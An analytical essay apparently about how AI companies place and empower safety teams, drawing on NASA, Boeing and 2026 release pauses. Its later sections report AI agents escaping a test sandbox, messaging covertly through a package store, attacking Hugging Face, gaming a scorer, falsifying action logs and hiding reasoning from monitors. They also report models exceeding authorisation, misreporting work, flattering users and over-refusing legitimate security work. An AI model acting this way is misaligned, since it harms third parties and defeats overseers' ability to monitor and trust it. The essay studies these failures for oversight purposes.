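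The comparison with banks describes the conflict between people who profit from a risk and people who check it well, but it is less accurate about the checking itself. Banks have long records of which loans went bad, so a risk officer can compare forecasts with results and show that a colleague was wrong. AI companies have no comparable record of catastrophes, and a safety researcher often has to argue from a laboratory test about something that has never happened. With so little proof, the researcher depends even more than a risk officer does on rank and on a manager who will listen. Regulators can also examine a bank's risk controls and demand changes, which gives a risk officer outside support that AI safety staff mostly lack.

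### NASA after the loss of Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, and all seven astronauts died. A piece of insulating foam had struck the left wing during launch and damaged its heat shield. Foam had come off on earlier flights without disaster, and managers had begun to treat it as a maintenance problem. Some engineers wanted pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit, but the mission managers didn't obtain them.

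In August 2003, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organisation as well as the foam that struck the shuttle. NASA had safety staff, but they were funded by the programme they were meant to check, and they said very little during the mission. Shuttle managers had to balance safety against cost and schedule, and they also decided whether to relax technical requirements.

The Board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and alone could grant exceptions to them. It would decide which events counted as abnormal, analyse hazards across the whole vehicle and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost. The Board had looked at the US Navy's nuclear reactor and submarine safety programmes, which kept control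 of technical requirements away from the people under pressure to meet a deadline.

The new authority would need excellent engineers who knew the vehicle well, so the Board's plan wouldn't keep safety experts away from engineers. But the shuttle programme wouldn't control the authority's budget. The Board also wanted NASA to strengthen the office that brought the shuttle's parts together.

The shuttle flew 22 more missions without losing a crew before it retired in 2011, but this is weak evidence that the Board's proposal worked. NASA had lost two shuttles in 113 flights, and at that rate there was about a two-thirds chance that the next 22 would all return safely anyway. NASA also changed the fuel tank and started inspecting the heat shield in orbit, and it implemented the proposal in a modified form. The recommendation therefore rests mainly on the investigators' detailed account of one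 disaster, written with hindsight.

For AI companies, the most useful part is the control of exceptions. A safety framework sets thresholds, but somebody has to decide whether a strange test result counts. If a model cheats on a test and its release causes no trouble, staff may treat the next case as normal, as NASA did with foam strikes on the shuttle. Someone who isn't responsible for the launch is more likely to ask whether the company was just lucky.

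An AI version of this authority would have less to enforce. Engineers had a fairly clear idea of what a shuttle's heat shield had to withstand, and the same few shuttles flew for decades. AI developers can't yet specify as precisely how a model should behave, and they replace models within months. A group that only checked written requirements could miss the most important problems, so the authority would also need people who can keep up with the researchers building each new model and try to break it in ways nobody has written down.

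### Boeing's employees as safety inspectors

Aviation combines the two designs. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has to certify new American airliners, lets selected employees of the manufacturer do much of the checking. At Boeing, these employees act for the FAA when they approve a design, but Boeing pays them. They know the aircraft well and can start early, the advantages Chen claims for integration. On paper, they also have a separate duty to the regulator.

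Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty reading from one sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development. An international panel of aviation regulators reported in 2019 that the certification documents had not evaluated MCAS as a complete and integrated function. Many capable people had examined parts of the system, but the process did not assess those parts together.

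In 2016, Boeing had also surveyed the employees who acted for the FAA. Of those who responded, 39% perceived potential undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A House of Representatives committee published the figures in 2020. They show that a formal duty to a regulator didn't stop many of these employees from worrying about their employer. They don't show that pressure caused either crash, and an employee can feel pressure and still make the right decision.

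Boeing later reorganised the unit. In 2024, an expert panel convened by the FAA at Congress's request found that the change had reduced opportunities for interference, but that managers could still retaliate, especially through pay and decisions about whom to furlough first. An AI company that moves safety staff into product teams should expect the same problem if product managers write the annual reviews of those staff.

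Company employees can do safety checks. American airlines went almost 16 years without a major fatal crash, from February 2009 to January 2025, while manufacturers' staff did much of the certification. But this arrangement has advantages that AI companies lack. An airliner can't carry passengers without a certificate, the FAA can take work back from the manufacturer, and investigators study every serious accident. An AI safety researcher usually has no regulator to support her. Since the aviation arrangement couldn't fully protect Boeing's inspectors, her position in the company's structure is unlikely to protect her.

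### Which work to integrate and which to separate

Some safety work can only be done by people in the group that builds the model. Examples include removing rewards that teach a model to cheat, building safeguards into a product, and correcting a model that treats some groups unfairly. A separate department would mostly delay this work. Mistakes in it are also easier to catch later, provided that someone else tests the result.

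A separate team should judge that result, which includes setting the score that counts as dangerous, deciding whether a model has reached it, granting exceptions and investigating incidents. People are tempted to move a threshold after a disappointing score, especially when a launch is a week away, and researchers who have worked on a model for months may sincerely believe it deserves the benefit of the doubt. The loss of the space shuttle Columbia is a clear warning against letting the same managers balance the schedule and grant exceptions.

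Specialists in biology and cybersecurity can work in different teams, and will probably do better work among people who understand their subject. But the company also needs a small group that receives all their results, looks for combinations no specialist would notice, and asks about dangers nobody is testing for. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group could do this when a model comes up for assessment. It is less clear whether a committee of busy leaders could do it every day between releases, when problems are easiest to fix.

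Testing for dangerous capabilities is the hardest job to place. A tester who doesn't know the latest ways of getting good work out of a model will underestimate what an attacker could do with it, so testers need to work closely with the researchers. But their findings can stop those researchers from getting what they want. The best compromise is for testers to work alongside the training team while a manager outside it decides their pay, promotion and project assignments.

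A separate safety team has drawbacks even when its only job is to assess other teams' work. Engineers may be less frank with colleagues who can delay their work, and a team that depends on what others choose to tell it can learn of problems late. It should therefore receive test results and incident logs automatically. A start-up with 30 employees can't afford all this, but it can at least require one named person who isn't in charge of the launch to sign the assessment.

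Chen is right that safety staff should be involved early, and moving them closer to research may well help OpenAI train safer models, but OpenAI could have done this without giving them the same boss. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports that OpenAI's "research leaders" publicly explained the dismissals, which took place in October 2026 over what the company called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Under the merged structure, research leaders can also settle a disagreement between safety and research before Altman or the board has heard both sides.

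## Whether safety teams can delay or stop a release

Involving safety staff early is useful, but they learn how much influence they have when they try to hold back a product their company wants to launch. To judge such a case, an outsider needs to know what the staff found, what they asked for, what the leaders did, and what else could explain the decision. The request is usually the hardest part to discover. If a team asks for two months and gets two weeks, the public may hear only that the company delayed a launch for safety reasons.

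### Releases that went ahead

OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board, which was supposed to approve important uses of OpenAI's models in advance. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the safety board's approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the test to The New York Times in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied using any OpenAI model in it, but days later admitted that a small test had included an early version of GPT-4 and that the safety board hadn't reviewed it beforehand. According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI's independent directors learned of the test when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway.

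A safety board can stop a launch only if someone submits it for review. Nobody submitted this test, so the board had no chance to find problems or request changes. Microsoft's engineers may have thought of the test as a small experiment rather than a release, and perhaps nobody meant to avoid the review.

In May 2024, OpenAI launched GPT-4o a day before Google's developer conference. The Washington Post reported that the Preparedness team had about a week to test the model for catastrophic risks, and that OpenAI had sent staff invitations to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the newspaper. A member of the team said they had enough time to complete the tests, but that this was not the best way to do them. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its staff.

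More time might not have changed the result. That August, OpenAI published ratings for GPT-4o of medium risk on persuasion and low risk in the other areas it tracked, and its framework at the time allowed the release of a medium-risk model. The fixed launch date is more troubling, because if the testers had found a serious problem, they would have had to ask leaders to cancel a launch for which the company had already arranged a celebration.

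OpenAI has described one case in which it overrode a warning. In April 2025, it prepared an update to GPT-4o, having trained the new version partly to produce answers that users would give a thumbs-up. Automated tests looked good, and people in a small trial seemed to like the update, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged rash decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after the release, and later called the decision to launch "the wrong call".

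The testers seem to have raised a doubt without asking for a halt, and they were more concerned about tone and style than about flattery itself. A company could release very few updates if it cancelled every one that prompted a hunch. But the trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery, so the good result was partly due to the flattery. OpenAI said afterwards that it would block launches over problems with a model's behaviour even when the evidence was a matter of judgement.

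### OpenAI's training pauses in 2026

Immediately after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever the models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It then checked each kind of work before allowing that work to resume. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for the latest models it planned to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller-scale training and evaluations continued.

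OpenAI said it acted because of the attack and because of early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. Safety teams exist to give warnings like the one about Astra. But the attack alone might have persuaded any sensible company to stop and repair its systems, so it is impossible to tell how much the warning influenced the decision.

Financial motives don't clearly explain the pause. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to go public. Either another escape or a long delay could have frightened investors, and OpenAI said its new security work had already caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

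The large training run restarted on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and said that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test of jailbreaks for hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The company also limited the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first.

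There were reasons to wait longer. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor, even though it behaved better in OpenAI's tests. Britain's AI Security Institute also found Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The Critical rating led to a delay of several weeks, stronger safeguards and limited access, but did not stop the release. OpenAI's framework is designed to work roughly this way, and staff who think no available protection is good enough have to persuade the leadership.

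OpenAI's staff have a clearer right to stop an activity during training than before a release. Under rules the company described in August, a likely violation of an important security boundary triggers an alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. People who want to continue therefore have to show that the alarm is false, whereas before a release, people with concerns often have to show that there is a problem, as did the testers who thought the April 2025 update felt wrong.

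This procedure had its first known test on 20 September, when a research model that was supposed to be working offline used a network flaw to reach a public chatbot. Mint reported that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later. Either staff took much longer than the August rule allows, or they didn't treat the alert as top priority. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop further output from research jobs within 35 seconds of an order, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of the company's November policy by the Chinese news site IT之家. The control would help only if staff gave the order quickly.

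OpenAI then paused training, evaluations and tool use with its most capable models for 11 days. It set teams of AI agents to attack its own research systems, and they found ways to escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. The company fixed the weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, according to a company post quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause was worthwhile, since it uncovered flaws that a model could have used. But OpenAI's leaders again acted after something had gone wrong. Stopping expensive work is harder when a colleague has only predicted an escape than when one has just happened.

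### Products that OpenAI held back

In July 2025, OpenAI postponed an open-weight model planned for release the following week. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* quotes Altman as saying the company needed more safety tests because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back". This is a good reason for extra caution, because OpenAI couldn't withdraw downloaded copies the way it withdrew the sycophantic ChatGPT update. Although reported as indefinite, the delay lasted less than four weeks. The release had already slipped once that summer, so the model may also have needed work unrelated to safety.

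OpenAI shelved a planned erotic mode for ChatGPT in March 2026. According to The Daily Perspective's *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026), the age-checking system made too many mistakes, and advisers warned that the feature could become a "suicide coach". Staff objected, but investors also had doubts, and the company was moving away from risky consumer products. Because business and safety reasons both favoured shelving the mode, the decision is little evidence of what leaders do when the two conflict.

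The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 is more informative. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, in October. In internal tests, the model sometimes continued a project without asking for permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, though OpenAI didn't say which ones. It was also less likely to give up on a difficult task, which is useful in an agent but may also make it less likely to stay within its instructions.

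The Irish Times' *ChatGPT maker OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation and telling users about its work. She added that the company's standard for shipping a model to users is "extremely high". Her role in explaining the decision suggests that her staff's tests were important to it. Her comments do not make clear whether her team asked the leadership to cancel the release or other executives looked at the results and cancelled it themselves.

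OpenAI also had commercial and political reasons to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product, so customers might have complained even if the model never caused serious harm. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and could keep selling it. OpenAI's models had broken into Australian government websites in June, and the company published an apology the day after news of GPT-6.1 came out. Releasing a model it knew to be worse at respecting limits would have been hard to explain.

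Shelving the model was less useful to OpenAI as publicity than it might seem. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the decision only after The Wall Street Journal had revealed it. The news came a day before OpenAI's developer conference, where the company would presumably have preferred to announce a new model.

Several academics welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford wanted independent oversight because such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it strange that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. He pointed out that OpenAI hadn't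 released enough information to show how likely the model was to hurt anyone.

Even with these doubts, GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest public example of safety tests stopping a release at a frontier company. Testing revealed the faults, and OpenAI gave up a planned launch even though the model had not caused an accident. The company might not do the same for a danger that customers would never notice. It would have much weaker commercial reasons to withhold a model that worked perfectly for paying users but gave a little help to someone making a biological weapon.

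### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. It removed the promise in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Under the new policy, Anthropic no longer has to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors.

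Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on without them, because the least careful companies would set the pace. It also said that governments had moved slowly and that one company could hardly achieve some of the strictest safeguards alone. This reasoning resembles Karnofsky's case for staying in the industry. A single company's pause would plausibly have little effect on the total danger, especially if several rivals were close behind.

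However, the same was true when Anthropic made the promise, and a promise to pause is only useful if it still applies when pausing would hurt the company. Its change of mind is understandable if it had hoped in 2023 that governments and rivals would soon accept similar limits, as it may have. Dropping a promise openly is also more honest than keeping one that the leadership no longer intends to honour. But anyone who relied on the old policy learned that a company can withdraw such a promise as conditions become more dangerous.

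The change probably weakened Anthropic's safety staff in arguments with the leadership. Under the old policy, they could try to show that the company lacked adequate safeguards and then point to its promise. Now they may also have to discuss how far ahead of its rivals Anthropic is, a question about business and competitors' research on which a biologist or an alignment researcher has no special authority.

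Earlier in 2026, Anthropic reversed three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview, whose release it later restricted. Three days is a small loss, so this is only weak evidence of what the company would do if a whole launch were at stake.

A larger delay followed in the autumn. In August, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough to continue without slowing down. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company would start pre-training its next flagship model in January instead of November. Pre-training is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of data. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay of at least six weeks. The company had decided to require better safeguards and alignment than it had at the time, and would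 wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Smaller-scale research continued and would make up some of the lost time.

Anthropic delayed without an accident prompting it, so this delay is better evidence of foresight than OpenAI's pauses were. It also risked disappointing shareholders, since the company had gone public 11 days earlier. But Amodei used the same essay to ask for federal laws that would bind every frontier developer, and he is more persuasive if his own company has already slowed down.

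A delay ordered by a cautious chief executive also does not show that the safety team is powerful. Amodei may have acted on his staff's advice or decided largely by himself. If it was his own idea, the safety staff might be unable to get a similar delay from a successor who cared less about the danger.

### Pressure from staff

AI companies depend on a fairly small number of skilled researchers, who can easily find other jobs. Employees can therefore put pressure on leaders even when they have no formal say in a release. Wiblin argues that objections, resignations and publicity have achieved a lot given how little effort people have put into them. He thinks that many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and that leaders fear staff will be harder to keep and replace if they decide they are working for "the bad guys".

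The most dramatic threat by employees to quit so far was over who ran the company, not whether to release a model. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within days. Staff can overturn a decision when nearly all of them agree. But many of OpenAI's employees also had a financial reason to want him back, because the crisis had put their valuable stakes in the company at risk. Safety staff who tried to stop a profitable release would probably face colleagues with a financial interest in it going ahead.

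Staff supported slower development in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", a milder form of pressure than resigning. Signing a letter is much easier than leaving a job, so leaders have to guess how many signatories would leave. Open letters may still be useful because they let worried employees see how many others agree with them.

Anonymous interviews carry less risk for the people who give them. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. The sources said many employees no longer believed the most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. According to them, some of these models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted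 the companies to stop training new models altogether. Employees also said they feared executives would put profit before safety.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us" and that it had already delayed pre-training to improve security. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* noted that the Axios report included no response from any executive to the specific charge about profit.

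Two dozen sources are enough to show that more than a few people are worried, but not how common the worry is at companies with thousands of employees, partly because people who are alarmed have more reason to talk to a journalist. The report can't have caused Anthropic's six-week delay, which Amodei announced six days after the report was published, because the company had already mentioned a delay in its reply. The private arguments behind the report may have contributed to the delay.

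Senior people at the companies share some of these concerns. Two days before the Axios report, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits that no developer would cross until researchers could understand and monitor AI better. Altman praised the proposal. *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026) reports that Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be or when it should begin. Staff and executives may therefore agree that the industry should slow down but disagree about whether to release the next model.

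Some people at both companies have debated a compromise: restricting the most powerful models to internal use. This would keep the models away from criminals and might satisfy employees who object mainly to public release. But the risks of internal deployment would remain. As Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Staff worried about losing control of a model would achieve little by persuading the company not to release it.

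Employees who speak up also risk losing their jobs, and OpenAI may have reminded them of this in October 2026 when it dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The three had warned colleagues about new model designs that could make AI more capable but harder to understand, and had pushed for more cooperation with other companies on safety. OpenAI asked them to unlock their personal phones while investigating a suspected leak about the design of its models, and found disappearing messages on Signal, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The company says it fired them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, "not for raising safety concerns or speaking out". They deny responsibility for the leak and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled.

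OpenAI fired three outspoken safety researchers on the same afternoon. The company has a legitimate interest in protecting its designs and may know things it can't publish, but other employees see only the firings. *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, in The Hans India, quotes an open letter in which the researchers warned that dismissals like theirs were "chilling the open culture" of the company. If colleagues agree, the firings could reduce pressure from staff even if OpenAI's reasons were good.

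Resigning is safer than leaking, but a person can do it only once. Jan Leike left OpenAI the week it launched GPT-4o, and his public criticism embarrassed the company but didn't stop the product. His team also lost one of its most senior advocates. A resignation does the most good when leaders expect others to follow, or when the person has information that makes a regulator or journalist look more closely.

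### Refusals that stay private

Outsiders rarely hear about products that a company decided not to launch, as Metcalf and colleagues noted in their study of ethics teams. Engineers may also remove a risky feature because they expect the safety team to object, and safety staff may not ask for a delay because they expect leaders to refuse. Outsiders can't see these decisions either.

The public cases could be misleading. In a hypothetical example, safety staff at each of two companies object to 20 launches. At the first company, leaders privately accept 18 objections and overrule two, both of which leak. At the second, leaders overrule 18, but only two of those leak. A journalist would know of two overruled objections at each company and might conclude that the companies were equally careless. If the second company then had a serious accident and announced a long pause, it might even seem more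 responsible than the first.

The example is extreme, but the well-known pauses of 2026 raise the same problem. Both of OpenAI's training pauses followed escapes by its own models. By late October, the company had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Any of those organisations might complain, sue or contact a regulator. Lawyers could have recommended a pause for that reason alone, and their advice may have counted for more than the safety team's.

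California law gives large developers another reason to hold back a release. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking the safety framework that the developer itself published. That is a small sum for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, but deliberately breaking the law would also look bad in court after an accident. A safety researcher who can show that a release would violate the framework therefore has an ally in the legal department. This gives the safety team more influence, but that influence depends partly on the law and on a framework that the company can rewrite.

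A pause is just as useful to the public when the company's motives are legal or commercial, because a dangerous model does no harm to outsiders while it is secure and switched off. But the motive helps predict the company's next decision. A company that stops only after accidents will be too late if the first accident is a catastrophe, and one that withholds only unreliable products will release a dangerous model that its customers like.

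Public cases suggest that safety staff can often get stronger safeguards and a delay of days or weeks, and that test results can sometimes help stop a whole release. There is no well-documented case of leaders permanently giving up a successful, profitable model solely because their safety team warned of a danger that had not yet occurred, though such a case may exist in private. Companies could provide better evidence without revealing how their models work. For each major launch, they could record what the safety team recommended, how long a delay it requested and what the leaders decided, then publish the totals once a year.

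## Which dangers a company's safety team can and cannot reduce

Many of the dangers of AI would be unaffected even if a company did everything its safety team recommended. How much the team can reduce a particular danger depends on whether the harm involves the company's own model, whether the team can detect it in time, and whether the company can prevent it alone or the same harm would happen some other way.

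If a criminal asks ChatGPT to write a fraudulent email, OpenAI may well notice, but the criminal can use another chatbot if OpenAI closes the account. Job losses are similarly hard for one company to prevent, because an employer who can't buy its model can usually buy another company's. But if a model breaks out of OpenAI's own test environment, OpenAI can stop it without anyone else's help. If the model belongs to a rival, OpenAI's safety team probably won't hear about the escape until it is over.

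### Misuse by customers

The simplest safeguard is a model that refuses harmful requests. Anthropic tests this by giving the model prompts that break its rules and counting how often it answers harmlessly. Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card* reports a rate of 98.76% for Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025, up from 97.27% for the previous model. Opus 4.5 reached 99.78% a few months later, and *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on that model, calls the test saturated, meaning scores are too close to 100% to be informative. Newer models don't always score higher. Claude Mythos Preview scored 97.84%, about 1.4 points below Opus 4.6, according to *Section 8*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's figures.

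A score of 98% or 99% doesn't mean that Anthropic stops that share of misuse, because people who want to do harm can disguise a request, split it into innocent-looking parts or keep trying. If each attempt had a 1.24% chance of success, as Opus 4.1's score might suggest, and attempts were independent, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 71% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with about 20% at Opus 4.5's rate. Real attempts aren't independent, and Anthropic might close the account before the hundredth, but the example shows why a small improvement near 100% can be valuable.

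Stricter refusals also hinder honest users. In Anthropic's test, Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests, compared with 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that in cybersecurity tests of its coding product, Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Fortune reported that when Hugging Face was attacked in July 2026, it turned to a Chinese open-source model after the guardrails on American models had hindered its defence. Anthropic tries to limit this problem by releasing its most capable model in two forms. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September version, Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5.1 is the same model with a different level of safeguards.

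Companies also look for people who get past the refusals. Between February 2024 and October 2025, OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks that had broken its rules, according to its *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, including only cases with enough detail to analyse, and found that attackers were using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. Nobody knows how many abusers either company missed, so a rise in bans could mean better detection or more abuse.

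Some of the people Anthropic caught had already done a lot of damage. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a group, probably working for Russian intelligence, that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government authority in North Africa. In another case, criminals stole a victim's key for an AI service and used it to attack other organisations for about three weeks. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable, so they probably make its detection look slower than it usually is. They still show that "disrupted" can mean the company closed an account long after the harm began.

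Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in the period, apart from one case of illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers to copy its abilities. The stronger safeguards on those models may have worked, criminals may have had less access to them, or Anthropic may have missed some misuse. But the Russian group and the thieves carried out serious attacks with weaker models, so keeping criminals away from the best models is not enough to prevent such attacks.

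Abusers also move between companies. One of OpenAI's October 2025 cases was an influence operation, probably from Russia, that had returned after earlier action against it and was using ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) reported that people may use different models at different stages of an operation, along with ordinary websites and social media accounts. A ban is unlikely to stop propaganda or phishing for long, since many models can help with both. It is more useful against someone who needs help that only one or two models can give.

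### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could break into computer systems. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers already used, and the other was a research model OpenAI never intended to release. The test, ExploitGym, gives AI agents flawed software to attack inside a sandbox. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents escaped the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face while looking for ways to cheat on the test.

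OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* dates the first warning signs to May, when agents that couldn't finish their training tasks began leaving notes for one another in a shared store of software packages. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in that store to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team noticed some of the notes and the forbidden internet access.

On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders correctly traced it to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package store as a message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later the agents' activity crashed the store, and on 5 July responders discovered agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the store, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The leaders of incident response still didn't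 know about the message board or understand its significance.

Agents got back onto the internet the next day through another flaw. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, ran code on its production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had attacked it. OpenAI contacted the company a day later, but only as a customer worried about its own data. After a new alert on 19 July, staff at OpenAI investigated again, and on 20 July they found stolen credentials that linked OpenAI's models to the attack.

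Two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack, a small minority of the tens of thousands of agents in the tests. But once the attack was under way, over 90% of the agents active on the board quickly joined it. According to the investigators, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but reasoned that it would help the other agents.

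Many of the agents had an impossible task. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce the answers without doing the tasks, but wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and disqualify them. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

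At least 20% of the agents the investigators studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. This is a problem for safety staff, who rely on such records. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. That is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding, unless the investigators were reading a different record.

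OpenAI's staff or tools detected a problem at least three times before the attack, so the main failure was in how people responded. On 5 July, for example, engineers repaired software that agents had broken into, but they didn't deal with the behaviour of the models that had found the flaw, and the models soon found another.

Some of that behaviour came from training. OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that an agent that was supposed to recreate a program without seeing it had gained access to the original, copied it and earned a reward. Cheating of this kind became more common over the training runs that produced the research model. Holden Karnofsky had suggested searching for accidental rewards like these, and this incident is a strong reason for companies to have staff do this before a model reaches a cybersecurity test.

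### What OpenAI changed after the attack

OpenAI already used automated monitors to read its models' written reasoning, but it had focused on models that helped staff write code and paid less attention to research. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing with tools when a model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. In August it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. OpenAI has also cut back its research systems' access to the internet and started work on a way to stop a particular kind of test across the company. It is clarifying who can decide to pause or end an activity.

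OpenAI says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This may be true, but OpenAI now knows what to look for. The outside investigators didn't check the claim, because OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs were outside their scope. They also concentrated on 7 to 13 July, so the public has only OpenAI's account of the signals it missed in May.

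An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, which they failed to do on 27 June. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing may therefore matter more than the monitors, although staff took much longer than 30 minutes to stop the run in September.

### METR's Frontier Risk Report and Anthropic's tests

METR had warned of a similar danger two months before the attack. For its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, it studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and received private information about how the companies used them. It concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents couldn't have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation,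 or kept it going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected this to become substantially easier in the coming months.

The July attack largely fits METR's conclusion. Agents worked together for days without the responsible leaders knowing, but once staff investigated the alert of 19 July, they found the connection within about a day. Shutting everything down took longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had stopped all work with that family of research models, then found another version still in use and shut it down on 29 July. A company can't reliably stop its models without a complete list of where they are running.

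METR also found that agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to complete difficult tasks, or to appear to have completed them. Outside artificial tests, it knew of no case in which agents had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power. This is somewhat reassuring, although the Hugging Face attack shows how much harm agents can do when they are only trying to pass a test.

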